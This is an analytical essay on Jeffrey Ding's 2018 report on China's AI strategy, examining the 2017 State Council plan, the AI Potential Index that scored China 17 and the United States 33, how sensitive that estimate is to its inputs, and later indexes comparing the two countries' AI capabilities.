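# Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" (2018) and its estimate of China's AI capabilities

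## What was the report, and how did it read China's 2017 AI plan?

*Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, is Jeffrey Ding's study of the Chinese government's strategy to lead the world in artificial intelligence. Ding, then a graduate student at the University of Oxford, wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its main subject is the New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. It also estimates China's progress using the AI Potential Index, which Ding devised and on which China scored 17 and the United States 33.

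Ding worked from his own translations of Chinese policy texts, figures he compiled on AI in China and elsewhere, and conversations with people who had consulted for the Chinese companies and institutions involved. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the study, Ding said he hoped it could serve as "a foundational document for further policy discussion and research". It has four parts: context (earlier Chinese plans and other countries' strategies), components (what the strategy consists of), capabilities (how strong China was) and consequences. In each part Ding disputed a different belief. These were that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that Beijing directs everything from the top, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses the safety and ethics of AI. He used the index to answer the arms-race claim, and documents and events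 to answer the other three.

### The 2017 plan and its targets

The plan was partly a response to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's great players of the board game Go, in March 2016. Two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council ranks China second in the world for AI papers and patents, but concedes that the country lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan is still ambitious, with three stages that each set a target for a "core" AI industry and a much larger one for "related" industries.

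| Year | Position China is to reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion | RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | RMB 400 billion | RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion | RMB 10 trillion |

At the exchange rate Ding used, the core targets come to about $22.5 billion, $60 billion and $151 billion. He read them as targets for gross output, which is everything an industry sells, whether to final users or as inputs to other industries. Gross output is larger than an industry's contribution to GDP because it counts some things twice. If one firm sells a chip for RMB 100 to a second firm, which builds it into a camera and sells the camera for RMB 300, gross output is RMB 400, although the camera is worth only RMB 300.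 DigiChina's translators chose the vaguer word "scale". The choice matters a good deal because "scale" could mean output, revenue or market size.

The other uncertainty is which technologies belong to the core. Ding called the line between core and related industries "fuzzy" and looked for guidance in a 2016 plan from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central economic planning ministry, and three other agencies. That plan separates core AI technologies, such as deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision, from eight other types that include smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots. By this division, a company that develops image recognition for any customer is in the core, while one that builds a self-driving car around it is in a related industry. But in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*,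 the Chinese statisticians Zhu, Geng and He later put industrial robots and drones inside the core, and they acknowledge that AI still has no generally recognised definition.

Ding assessed the first target using figures from iiMedia Research Group, a market research firm, which put the gross output of China's AI industry at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about RMB 15 billion in 2017. Reaching the planned RMB 150 billion by 2020 would require a tenfold increase in three years, an average of about 115 percent a year, whereas the later targets require only 20 to 22 percent a year. This difference may simply mean that the State Council had a larger starting figure in mind, a possibility Ding raised in a footnote.

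The evidence on this point is mixed. The 2016 plan set a goal of an AI market worth "hundreds of billions" of RMB by 2018, which is hard to reconcile with iiMedia's 15 billion. But a vice-minister of industry put the core industry at RMB 51 billion at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). That is roughly what one would expect from iiMedia's figures, and it would have left the industry needing to triple in a single year.

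On official figures, China beat both of the targets due so far. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, reported an AI industry of RMB 303.1 billion for 2020, according to Xinhua, which is twice the target. For 2025, the industry minister put the core industry above RMB 1.2 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target and already more than the goal for 2030. But these totals probably include more than the plan counted. CAICT's 2020 figure covers the whole "AI industry" and implies about RMB 263 billion for 2019, five times the vice-minister's core figure. Applications make up 55 percent of CAICT's own RMB 1.2 trillion for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026), and Ding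 would have classed many of those as related industry. Excluding all applications still leaves about RMB 540 billion for 2025, so China seems to have met that target on either count, but it may have missed the 2020 target on the narrower one.

### Planning before 2017

Ding traced China's AI push back to 2006, disputing the belief that it began with the 2017 plan. In 2006 the State Council issued a science and technology plan running to 2020, with estimated funding of RMB 500 billion. It launched sixteen "megaprojects" in fields such as chip manufacturing and nuclear reactors, and made "indigenous innovation", meaning less dependence on foreign technology, an explicit goal. In 2015 the government introduced "Internet Plus", a policy for turning China into a digital power, and in 2016 it added a three-year plan for AI under that policy. Another 2016 government plan listed AI sixth among 69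 major tasks. In February 2017 the government added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to a new list of fifteen megaprojects. Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the State Council published the 2017 plan.

Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, observed that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The State Council's plan itself, in DigiChina's translation, cites the Internet Plus programme for AI as already under way.

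The three-year plan of 2016 is a much stronger precedent than the 2006 plan, because it explicitly addressed AI and came more than a year before the State Council's strategy. The 2006 plan was hardly an AI policy, though it established the state-funded megaproject, a method the government later applied to AI. Ding noted that earlier support for AI had lacked substantial money and a place among the government's explicit long-term priorities, and that China's premier first used the term "artificial intelligence" in the annual government work report in 2017. The belief therefore seems wrong by a year or two rather than a decade. The 2017 plan built a national strategy on work that ministries, cities and companies had recently begun.

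### One strategy, many actors

Ding thought that the government bodies working on AI often failed to coordinate. The 2016 plan made four agencies responsible for the AI industry: the NDRC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The 2017 plan placed its implementation office under the science ministry and, by Ding's account, did not mention the other three. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, saw this as the science ministry claiming the lead role. When the office opened four months later, fifteen government bodies had a part in it. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own three-year AI plan, which is available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*.

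Earlier science planning had led to open conflict. During the drafting of the 2006 plan, officials steered it towards megaprojects, and scientists objected to the control this gave bureaucrats. In 2004 a group of prominent Chinese scientists aired the dispute in a special issue of *Nature*. The evidence of a feud over AI is thinner, since it consists largely of who went unmentioned in which document. The same four agencies also worked together in October 2017, when they led the founding of an industry alliance to carry out both plans, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Ding's claim is therefore safer as one about overlapping responsibilities than as one about infighting, although ministries can compete for authority and still sponsor an alliance together.

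His argument based on the private sector is stronger. The Chinese government had promoted biotechnology in much the same way since the 1980s, but the genomics company BGI raised $81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what the e-commerce company Alibaba raised. In October 2017, Alibaba announced $15 billion for research and development. A ministry could not treat a firm of that size as a mere contractor. Local governments also had their own money and aims, as Tianjin's fund shows.

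Even so, the companies were not independent. Ding reported that more than 35 technology firms had set up Communist Party committees, which check whether a company's operations serve the party's objectives, and that regulators had discussed taking 1 percent stakes that would come with board seats. In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national AI platforms in four separate fields. Ding therefore concluded that the central government guides, and that ministries, firms, laboratories and local governments respond to its signals while pursuing their own interests.

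### The four drivers

To connect these policies with capability, Ding divided AI development into four inputs, which he called drivers. A country needs each of them to develop AI, and its government can try to increase them.

Hardware means the chips that train and run AI systems. Ding saw China's strategy here as one of catching up. One example is an October 2017 science ministry project for chips to run neural networks. By 2021, these were meant to have 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of a named product from the American company Nvidia. The second driver is data, which AI systems learn from. A 2017 cybersecurity law prevented foreign firms from storing data on their Chinese customers abroad. Ding pointed out that this favours Chinese companies at home but discourages the pooling of data across borders.

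The third driver, research and algorithms, depends mostly on people. Under the "Thousand Talents" programme, the government offered RMB 3 million in grants and an allowance of RMB 1 million to scientists who would come to work in China full-time. It selected 1,510 people between 2009 and 2011, but several studies found that the best Chinese scientists abroad tended to stay there. The last driver is the commercial AI sector, which includes the companies and the investment behind them. Local governments and state-owned companies set up "guidance funds", which had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups. Ding added that none of the 911 funds had yet sold an investment at a profit.

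The four drivers depend on one another. Better graphics chips, for instance, improved the performance of existing algorithms, and new algorithms let researchers spread work over many more chips. A policy aimed at one driver can therefore affect the others, and a shortage in one can hold back the rest.

### AI safety and ethics

A few examples are enough to refute the literal belief that China had little or no discussion of AI safety. Ding's main example was a book on AI strategy that Tencent's research institute and scholars from CAICT published in November 2017. One chapter goes through the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines for beneficial AI from a conference in California that January, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI (Ding's translation). At a seminar to launch the book, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school described AI as a trend to embrace without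 excessive worry, and the head of a Beijing institute for communication law replied, in effect, that scholars should tackle the legal problems before they arise. Under the 2017 plan, China was also to have initial AI laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess the security of AI systems by 2025, though Ding noted that the plan gives no further specifics.

Alongside this, Ding reported low counts of Chinese participation abroad. Of more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference, only one worked at a Chinese institution: Andrew Ng of Baidu, who left the company soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had funded 37 researchers through its AI safety programme, none of them for work at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at the same university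 in Hong Kong.

The two sets of evidence are compatible because they measure different things. The counts cover only one Western organisation's initiatives, and being absent from its guest list doesn't necessarily mean a lack of interest. Ding established that a discussion existed, but a book and a seminar don't show how much influence their authors had on the government or on companies' laboratories, and he left that question open. The Tencent and CAICT writers also had a motive besides caution, since they presented leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to move from follower to leader. Ding connected this with Chinese success in international standard-setting, where a Huawei director had just become chair of a new committee on AI.

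### Military use, the economy and social control

Ding was more cautious about China's military use of AI than much of the press in 2017. A Chinese general had said the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution", and Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, had argued that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) regarded AI as a "trump card". Ding granted that AI could transform Chinese warfare in the long run, but stressed that the material evidence was limited, that the most sensitive projects are secret, and that the PLA had no settled view. He thought its investments in drone swarms and smarter missiles could serve limited and defensive aims, such as protecting China's nuclear deterrent or offsetting American superiority in the Western Pacific, though American planners might not consider the second aim defensive.

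Ding regarded economic benefit as the main and most immediate motive. The consultancy PwC had forecast that AI could raise China's GDP by up to 26 percent, more than any other country's, and the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that 51 percent of work activities there could be automated. Both were estimates of potential, made before AI had been widely adopted. Ding also warned that excessive investment could end in a bust. By the end of 2025, more than 30 percent of Chinese manufacturers with a turnover of at least RMB 20 million were using AI, according to figures from the industry minister reported by Xinhua.

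The government had been explicit about using AI for social control. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council expects AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and to play an "irreplaceable" role in keeping society stable. Ding cited a pilot in Shanghai that checked evidence in criminal cases, a police database of faces that was reportedly becoming the world's largest, and surveillance experiments in Xinjiang.

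However, he put the social credit system at the centre, and later research has corrected his account of it. Ding described a planned system that would constantly monitor all citizens and rank their trustworthiness, with a score that affected mortgages, jobs and children's schooling. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German China research institute MERICS, found that there would be no unified score for individuals and that the original plan had never included an all-encompassing one. The government had concentrated on files that record whether people and companies comply with the law, and had ended or restricted the local points schemes that went further. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford brief on research from 2024, likewise describes many experiments run by different agencies rather than a single system.

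Ding wrote that national implementation was at an early stage and that new privacy rules might prevent it, but he was wrong about the government's goal, for which he relied on an article in *WIRED*. He also expected AI to automate the handling of all this data, but Brussee found in *China's digital paradox* that people and fairly simple digital tools did almost all of the work.

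## How did the index arrive at 17 for China and 33 for the United States?

Ding built the AI Potential Index from eight proxy measures, figures he could count for both countries in place of things he couldn't measure directly. He expressed each one as a percentage of the world total and assigned it to one of the four drivers.

| Driver | Proxy measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
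| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market | 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing of FPGA chip-makers | 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile users | 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | Not stated | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at the AAAI conference | 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies | 2017 | 23% | 42% |
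| Commercial AI sector | Investment in AI companies | 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Equity funding of AI start-ups | 2017 | 48% | 38% |

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which holds one of the field's main annual conferences.

Ding first averaged the measures within each driver. China's two hardware figures, 4 and 7.6, average 5.8, and its three commercial figures, 23, 6.6 and 48, average 25.9. Data has only one measure, so it needed no averaging. He then averaged the four drivers, giving each the same weight:

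China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

Rounding gives the published scores of 17 and 33. China's score is 0.53 of the American one, hence "about half".

Because the index weights the drivers equally, the individual measures have very unequal weights. The mobile figure alone counts for a quarter of each country's score, while each commercial figure counts for a twelfth. If Ding had averaged all eight measures, China would have scored 17.9 and the United States 37.0, a ratio of 0.48.

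### What the score means

A score of 100 would mean that one country had complete control of AI technology. China's score of 17 means that its share of the world total, averaged over the four drivers, was about 17 percent. China and the United States together had about half of the total, and other countries had the rest.

Nearly everything in the index is an input to AI: chips, phone users, skilled people, companies and money. Only the conference presentations directly measure AI research results, and nothing in the index measures the quality of AI systems, so a country with a low score could still have the world's best face recognition. Ding presented the index as a measure of a country's AI "potential", which fits its contents. But he also wrote that China's AI "capabilities" were about half of America's, a stronger claim than a count of inputs can support.

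A plain average also lets a high score in one driver fully offset a low score in another, although Ding recognised that the drivers depend on one another. One alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the four driver scores and takes the fourth root, so one very low score pulls down the result. This would give China 15.0 and the United States 25.0, a ratio of 0.60. The US score drops more than China's because the US data score is so low.

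### Would China's data decide the matter?

China leads in only one driver, data, and some people thought this lead would be enough. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, called data the "primary means of production" for AI and expected China to be in the best position to exploit it. Ding used the index to calculate how important data would have to be for the two countries' scores to be equal.

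In hardware, research and the commercial sector combined, the United States has 124.6 points and China has 48.5, an American lead of 76.1. In data, China leads by 14.5 points, 20 to 5.5. The two countries' overall scores would be equal if data counted about 5.2 times as much as each of the other drivers (76.1 ÷ 14.5).

Ding concluded that the relative weight of data would have to be "over four times" as large for the two countries' totals to be equal, which is correct but lower than it needed to be. He multiplied the data scores by a factor x, divided the other drivers' scores by x, and solved for the x that made the totals equal, which is 2.29. Together, the two changes increase the relative weight of data by a factor of 2.29 × 2.29, or about 5.2. Ding reasoned only that each change was by a factor of more than two, so the combined change was more than four.

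At a weight of 5.2, data would make up about 64 percent of the index, so anyone who agrees with Lu has to believe that data matters more than chips, research and companies put together. This test is probably the most useful thing Ding did with the index, because it makes a vague claim about data specific enough to argue over. He also noted that data may deserve less weight because future algorithms might need less ready-made data, for example if robots train in simulations.

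Still, the 5.2 figure depends on the other measures being right. If we leave out hardware, on the grounds that Chinese companies could buy American chips, data needs to count only about 2.5 times as much as research or the commercial sector.

### How good were the hardware and data measures?

Hardware accounts for about 10 of the 15 points between the two countries, and both of its measures are rather indirect indicators of AI capability.

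The market shares of 50 and 4 percent come from the US Commerce Department, in the International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. They cover chips of every kind, including those for phones and televisions. They are shares of sales, grouped by where the seller has its headquarters, and they exclude the output of foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. A chip that an American firm designs and a Taiwanese foundry makes therefore counts as American. This is a reasonable measure of who controls chip design, but not of who has chips to run AI on. According to the same source, more than 80 percent of American semiconductor sales took place outside the United States, and China was the top export market. A Chinese laboratory with imported chips could train the same models as an American one, as long as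 the US government allowed the sale. Ding pointed out that it had already stopped Intel and others from selling China some high-powered chips.

The chip-financing measure rests on two FPGA makers in each country, which had raised $34.4 million in China and $192.5 million in the United States. Ding's check suggested that these sums covered every funding round since the companies began, although the measure is dated 2017. FPGAs were also an odd choice, since Ding wrote that graphics chips (GPUs) were the best option for training AI. Four of the ten leading American chip-makers specialised in GPUs, compared with none of the ten leading Chinese ones.

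Different choices of data would have raised or lowered China's score. Total financing for China's semiconductor industry was only 4.3 percent of the American total, according to a source Ding cited, whereas the FPGA figures put China at 18 percent. But two Chinese developers of AI processors, Cambricon and Horizon, raised $100 million each in 2017 (Peng 2018, *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*), and either sum is almost three times what the two Chinese FPGA companies had raised since their founding. Ding also left out supercomputers because their link to AI was speculative. Including them would have raised China's score considerably, since in June 2017 China had 31.8 percent of the world's 500 fastest and the United States had 33.6 percent.

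For the data measure, Ding found forecasts of China's share of the world's data (20 percent by 2020 and 30 percent by 2030) but none for the United States, so he used mobile users for both countries. The World Bank series he used counts subscriptions rather than people, as the definition in Our World in Data's *Mobile phone subscriptions* makes clear, and the American figure of 416.7 million is larger than the country's population. The difference matters little, because GSMA's *Number of Mobile Subscribers Worldwide Hits 5 Billion*, which covers individual subscribers in mid-2017, puts China at 21 percent of the world total and North America at 6 percent, close to Ding's shares.

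Ding's two percentages imply different world totals for mobile subscriptions. If China's 1.4 billion subscriptions are 20.0 percent of the total, the total is 7.0 billion, but if the United States' 416.7 million are 5.5 percent, it is about 7.6 billion. The Register's *Developing world hits 98.7 per cent mobile phone adoption* (2017) gives the International Telecommunication Union's total for 2016 as 7.51 billion. With that total, China's share would be about 18.6 percent and its overall score would fall slightly, to 16.8.

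The more serious weakness is that the number of phone subscriptions is a poor measure of a country's data for AI. The series covers any subscription that offers voice calls, so a basic handset counts as much as a smartphone in constant use. Ding noted that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans, which would favour China. But he also noted that companies may be able to pool data from users around the world, and American companies had many foreign users whom a count of American subscriptions leaves out. It isn't clear which correction is larger, so it isn't clear that China led in data.

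### How good were the research and commercial measures?

The conference figures came from a Japanese government institute's count for 2015 and were out of date when Ding published them. He acknowledged that leaving out 2016 and 2017 might misrepresent the current state of research, and it did. At the 2017 conference, China submitted 31 percent of the papers and the United States 30 percent, with China close behind in acceptances, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's report *第31回アメリカ人工知能学会報告*. The organisers had moved that conference by a week because the original dates clashed with Chinese New Year, according to *China’s Artificial-Intelligence Boom* (2017), an article in *The Atlantic*. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues reported in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* that the conference accepted 268 American papers and 265 Chinese ones, about a third of the total each, in February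 2018, a month before Ding's study appeared.

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the Japanese institute could count a presentation more than once if it had several authors. But the difference between 20.5 percent and a third is too large for method alone to explain. Conference acceptance is also a limited measure of quality. Shoham and colleagues found that other researchers cited American AI authors 83 percent more than the world average, and Ding reported that China lagged behind the United States and Britain in influential research.

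The other research measure, the number of AI experts, comes from a 2017 report by the investment database IT Juzi and Tencent's research institute, which focused on employees of AI companies. A country with more AI companies would therefore tend to score higher on both the research and commercial drivers. The count also gives all experts equal weight, although nearly half of those in the United States had more than ten years' work experience, compared with a quarter of those in China.

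For investment between 2012 and 2016, Ding used figures from the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank, which put the Chinese total at $2.6 billion, or 6.6 percent of the world's. IT Juzi and Tencent put it at $9.6 billion, or 33 percent, but didn't make clear what period they covered. The two sources' American totals are much closer, at $17.2 billion and $14.8 billion. Ding reported both estimates and attributed the disagreement to unclear definitions and a fast-changing industry, but he didn't explain why he used the lower Chinese total in the index.

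The start-up figure for 2017 has the opposite effect. China's share of world funding rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent, and a handful of deals accounted for much of the increase. Three computer vision companies, Face++, SenseTime and CloudWalk, raised $460 million, $410 million and $375 million, according to Peng. Together they received between 17 and 21 percent of China's total, depending on whether world funding was the $12.5 billion Peng gave or the $15.2 billion in MIT Technology Review's *China’s AI startups scored more funding than America’s last year* (2018). The United States still had half of the world's deals that year. China's share of funding fell after 2017, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*, so the index included a peak year and gave it the same weight as the five years before it.

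Ding's description of the commercial sector doesn't match his index either. He wrote that China's sector was "around one quarter the size of its U.S. counterpart", but his driver scores, 25.9 for China and 41.1 for the United States, imply 63 percent. None of the three measures gives a quarter. China had 55 percent as many companies as the United States, 15 percent as much investment in 2012–2016, and more start-up funding in 2017. Perhaps Ding wrote the sentence before he added the 2017 figure, or confused a quarter of the American sector with a quarter of the world's. If the quarter were right, China's overall score would be about 13, and its ratio to the American score about 0.41.

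### How firm is "about half"?

Ding called the index a "first-cut" and a "rough-guess measure" and said that the proxies were "not perfect by any means". He could only use measures with reliable figures for both countries, and couldn't quantify things like exceptional research talent or data quality. He used equal weights only as a starting point, because a survey of AI experts had found no agreement on which inputs matter most. He also warned against treating every driver as a contest, because the two countries traded chips, invested in each other's companies and wrote papers together.

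Ding cautioned that the specific numbers mattered less than their "relative sizes and differences". But the relative size of the two scores also depends on his choices. The table below shows how it changes when one choice is altered and the rest of the index stays the same. Ding did not publish these results. They are recalculated from his figures, with the 2018 conference shares taken from Shoham and colleagues.

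| Change to the index | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out data | 16.2 | 41.5 | 0.39 |
| Leave out start-up funding for 2017 | 14.4 | 32.9 | 0.44 |
| No change | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Use the higher estimate of earlier Chinese investment | 19.3 | 33.2 | 0.58 |
| Add supercomputers to hardware | 19.3 | 31.5 | 0.61 |
| Use conference papers from 2018 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 0.61 |
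| Use only 2017 start-up funding for the commercial sector | 22.7 | 31.8 | 0.71 |
| Leave out hardware | 20.9 | 28.0 | 0.75 |

The United States stays ahead in every row, which supports Ding's main point that China was not winning. The estimate of "half" is much weaker, since reasonable people could get anything from two-fifths to three-quarters from nearly the same evidence. Changing two things at once widens the range further. Leaving out data and the 2017 start-up figure lowers China's score to 0.30 of the American one. Leaving out hardware and using 2017 funding as the only commercial measure raises it to 1.05, slightly ahead of the United States. This version is hard to defend because it ignores chips and relies on one exceptional year, but it shows that even which country ranks first depends on counting America's lead in chips.

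## Was "about half" a good estimate?

Ding came to think that it wasn't. In October 2019, a year and a half after publication, he showed the index to an audience in London and said of its estimate, "I think this is not a good approximation". Part of the talk accompanies an interview from the same event, *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Ding recalled there that colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI had debated whether to release the index. One of the main things he would change was the count of mobile users, which has no meaningful bearing on, for instance, which country has a head start in self-driving cars.

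Ding also said in the talk that he had wanted the index to show roughly how far a country could get if it devoted all its resources to building advanced AI, so it made sense to count inputs. But while a government doing this could reassign engineers and buy chips, it couldn't turn phone contracts into footage of traffic, so the data measure doesn't show even what Ding intended.

### The AI abstraction problem

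Ding objected more broadly to treating "AI" as one thing in which a country can be ahead or behind, an error he later called the AI abstraction problem. He asked his audience to think of a technology as having both depth and width. Depth runs from the software libraries that programmers build with, through the algorithms that companies license, to finished products such as smart speakers. Width is the range of separate fields. For example, Chinese companies will naturally be better at processing Chinese, but we can infer little from this about how well they process English. The question of who is ahead has no definite answer until someone specifies the depth and the field.

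His example of the error in government was a set of export rules that the US Commerce Department proposed. The rules listed fourteen categories of emerging technology, including AI, robotics and advanced surveillance, although the last two also use AI. The AI category itself included branches of mathematics, classes of algorithm and particular kinds of hardware, so an official applying the list would struggle to tell what it excluded.

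The index has the same fault. Its count of companies gives equal weight to a firm that writes the basic software for deep learning and a firm that puts another company's model into a speaker. The index averages this count with figures for chips and phones, so the result doesn't measure China's capability in any specific use of AI.

Ding also warned of a "China abstraction problem", the habit of treating a country as a single actor. He described a vote on a 5G technical standard in which Lenovo, a Chinese company, sided with the American firm Qualcomm. Lenovo later had to apologise publicly amid an outcry that it had voted against Huawei. A national score adds companies like Lenovo and Huawei together as if they all worked for the same side.

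### What Ding put in its place

Ding had already reassessed China's AI capabilities before the talk, in written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. His June 2019 testimony, *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, divided the evidence in three ways and gave no overall score.

He first separated inputs, such as people, from outputs, such as research papers, and looked at the quality and quantity of both. China had 13 percent of the world's AI practitioners and the United States had 26 percent, the same shares that the 2018 index had listed as "AI experts". But of those who met a stricter standard of expertise, China had 2 percent and the United States had 41 percent. For papers, he compared how often other researchers cited each country's work with the world average. American authors did very well on this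 measure, as Shoham and colleagues had found.

The second division was by layer of the AI value chain, which runs from basic tools to products on sale. The foundation layer, at the bottom, includes open-source software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. American developers accounted for 66 percent of this software and Chinese developers for 13 percent. Ding argued in his talk that this lead gives a lasting advantage, because programmers who learn a company's tools improve them for free and often want to work there. The next two layers are the technology layer, where companies license algorithms to one another, and the application layer, where they sell products.

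Finally, Ding divided AI by subfield, since a country's position can differ from one to another. Facial recognition, in which Chinese companies patented heavily, was one of China's strongest areas, but Ding doubted it was worth much economically. He told Wiblin and Harris that people confuse the advantage an authoritarian government gains in controlling its population with an advantage in economic strength.

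Ding concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States, which still led in the quality of its inputs and research, in the foundation layer and in important subfields. This agreed with the index, which also put the United States ahead, because most of what he added was about quality, where the American lead was larger. For example, China had half as many practitioners as the United States but only a twentieth as many top experts. If he had averaged the new figures, "about half" would probably have looked too high.

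The testimony is a clear improvement because readers can see where each country leads and can disagree with one part without rejecting the rest. But an overall ranking still requires judgement. Saying that the United States is ahead overall, while China leads in some applications, assumes that foundations matter more than applications. Ding made such judgements in the index by choosing weights, and in the testimony by calling some layers fundamental. Someone who cares mainly about surveillance could accept all of his figures and conclude that China is ahead overall.

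### What other indexes found

Other researchers continued to produce single scores. The Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race* (2019) used 30 metrics in six categories and a method close to Ding's. It split the points for most metrics between China, the European Union and the United States in proportion to what each had. For example, China had 219 supercomputers, the United States 116 and the EU 92, so China received about half the points for that metric. Overall, the United States scored 44.2 points, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5.

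The centre then divided each metric by the size of the workforce. The United States' score rose to 58.2, China's fell to 17.5 and the EU moved into second place. The ratio of China's score to America's fell from 0.73 to 0.30, although the evidence was largely the same. The right version depends on the purpose, because total resources matter for military power or for training a very large model, while resources per worker better indicate how advanced an economy is.

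Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, gave the United States 68.1 and China 59.4, the closest result of any index here. They set a fixed low and high value for each indicator and scored each country by its position between the two. They weighted seven dimensions, from 20 percent for research and development to 10 percent for policy and governance. Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 points of America's 8.7-point lead, partly because federal and state governments had taken so many actions on AI legislation, which is a strange thing to count in a measure of capability. The method also shrinks some large differences. Li and Yin note that American private investment in AI was nearly 12 times China's in 2024, but the United States leads by only 14.8 to 11.2 on the dimension that includes investment.

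Peking University and a Chinese state institute publish a third index, which covers 46 countries and, according to Yuz.uz, uses 39 indicators. Its 2024 edition gave the United States 77.97 and China 58.01, as reported in The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows*. A year earlier the scores were 74.7 and 52.7, according to Yicai Global's *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year*.

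Stanford University's ranking comes closest to Ding's. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that groups indicators into pillars, with data up to 2024. The United States scored 78.6 and China 36.95, according to LatestLY's *Global AI Race India Emerges as Worlds 3rd Most Competitive AI Power*.

| Index | What a score measures | China | United States | Ratio |
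|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2018 | Average share of the world total | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2019 | Share of points split among three regions | 32.3 | 44.2 | 0.73 |
| The same, adjusted for workforce | Share of points split among three regions | 17.5 | 58.2 | 0.30 |
| Peking University, 2024 edition | Weighted indicators for 46 countries | 58.01 | 77.97 | 0.74 |
| Li and Yin, 2025 | Position between fixed low and high values | 59.4 | 68.1 | 0.87 |
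| Stanford, 2025 | Weighted indicators grouped in pillars | 36.95 | 78.6 | 0.47 |

China's scores of 17 and 59.4 are on different scales, so the increase does not show progress. Suppose the United States has 40 units, China has 20 and the rest of the world has 40. Ding's method scores each country by its share of the world total, which gives 40 and 20, a ratio of one half. A method that scores 10 units as 0 and 50 units as 100 gives the same countries 75 and 25, a ratio of one third. If every country doubled its total, Ding's scores would stay the same, but under the other method China would rise to 75 and the United States would exceed the top of the scale. The ratios are therefore no safer to compare over time than the scores.

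Even the direction of change depends on the index. In Peking University's index, the gap narrowed from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024. But in November 2024 Ray Perrault, who directs the steering committee of Stanford's AI Index, said in The Independent that "the gap is actually widening", citing American investment. The indexes may disagree because they cover different periods, but more likely they gave different weight to money.

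### The drivers in 2025 and 2026

Separate measures give a better picture. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. The investment figures come from the same report, as summarised by Quartz. The share of computing power comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues with the research group Epoch AI.

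| Driver | Ratio in Ding's index | Recent measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.13 | AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | 15% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Hardware | 0.13 | Data centres, 2025 | 449 | 5,427 | 0.08 |
| Research | 0.45 | Citations of AI papers, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.63 |
| Research | 0.45 | Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 | 0.89 |
| Research | 0.45 | Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
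| Commercial sector | 0.63 | Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4bn | $285.9bn | 0.04 |

The United States is still far ahead in hardware. The supercomputer figures are more useful than the count of data centres, which ignores size, but they cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The lead also depends on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

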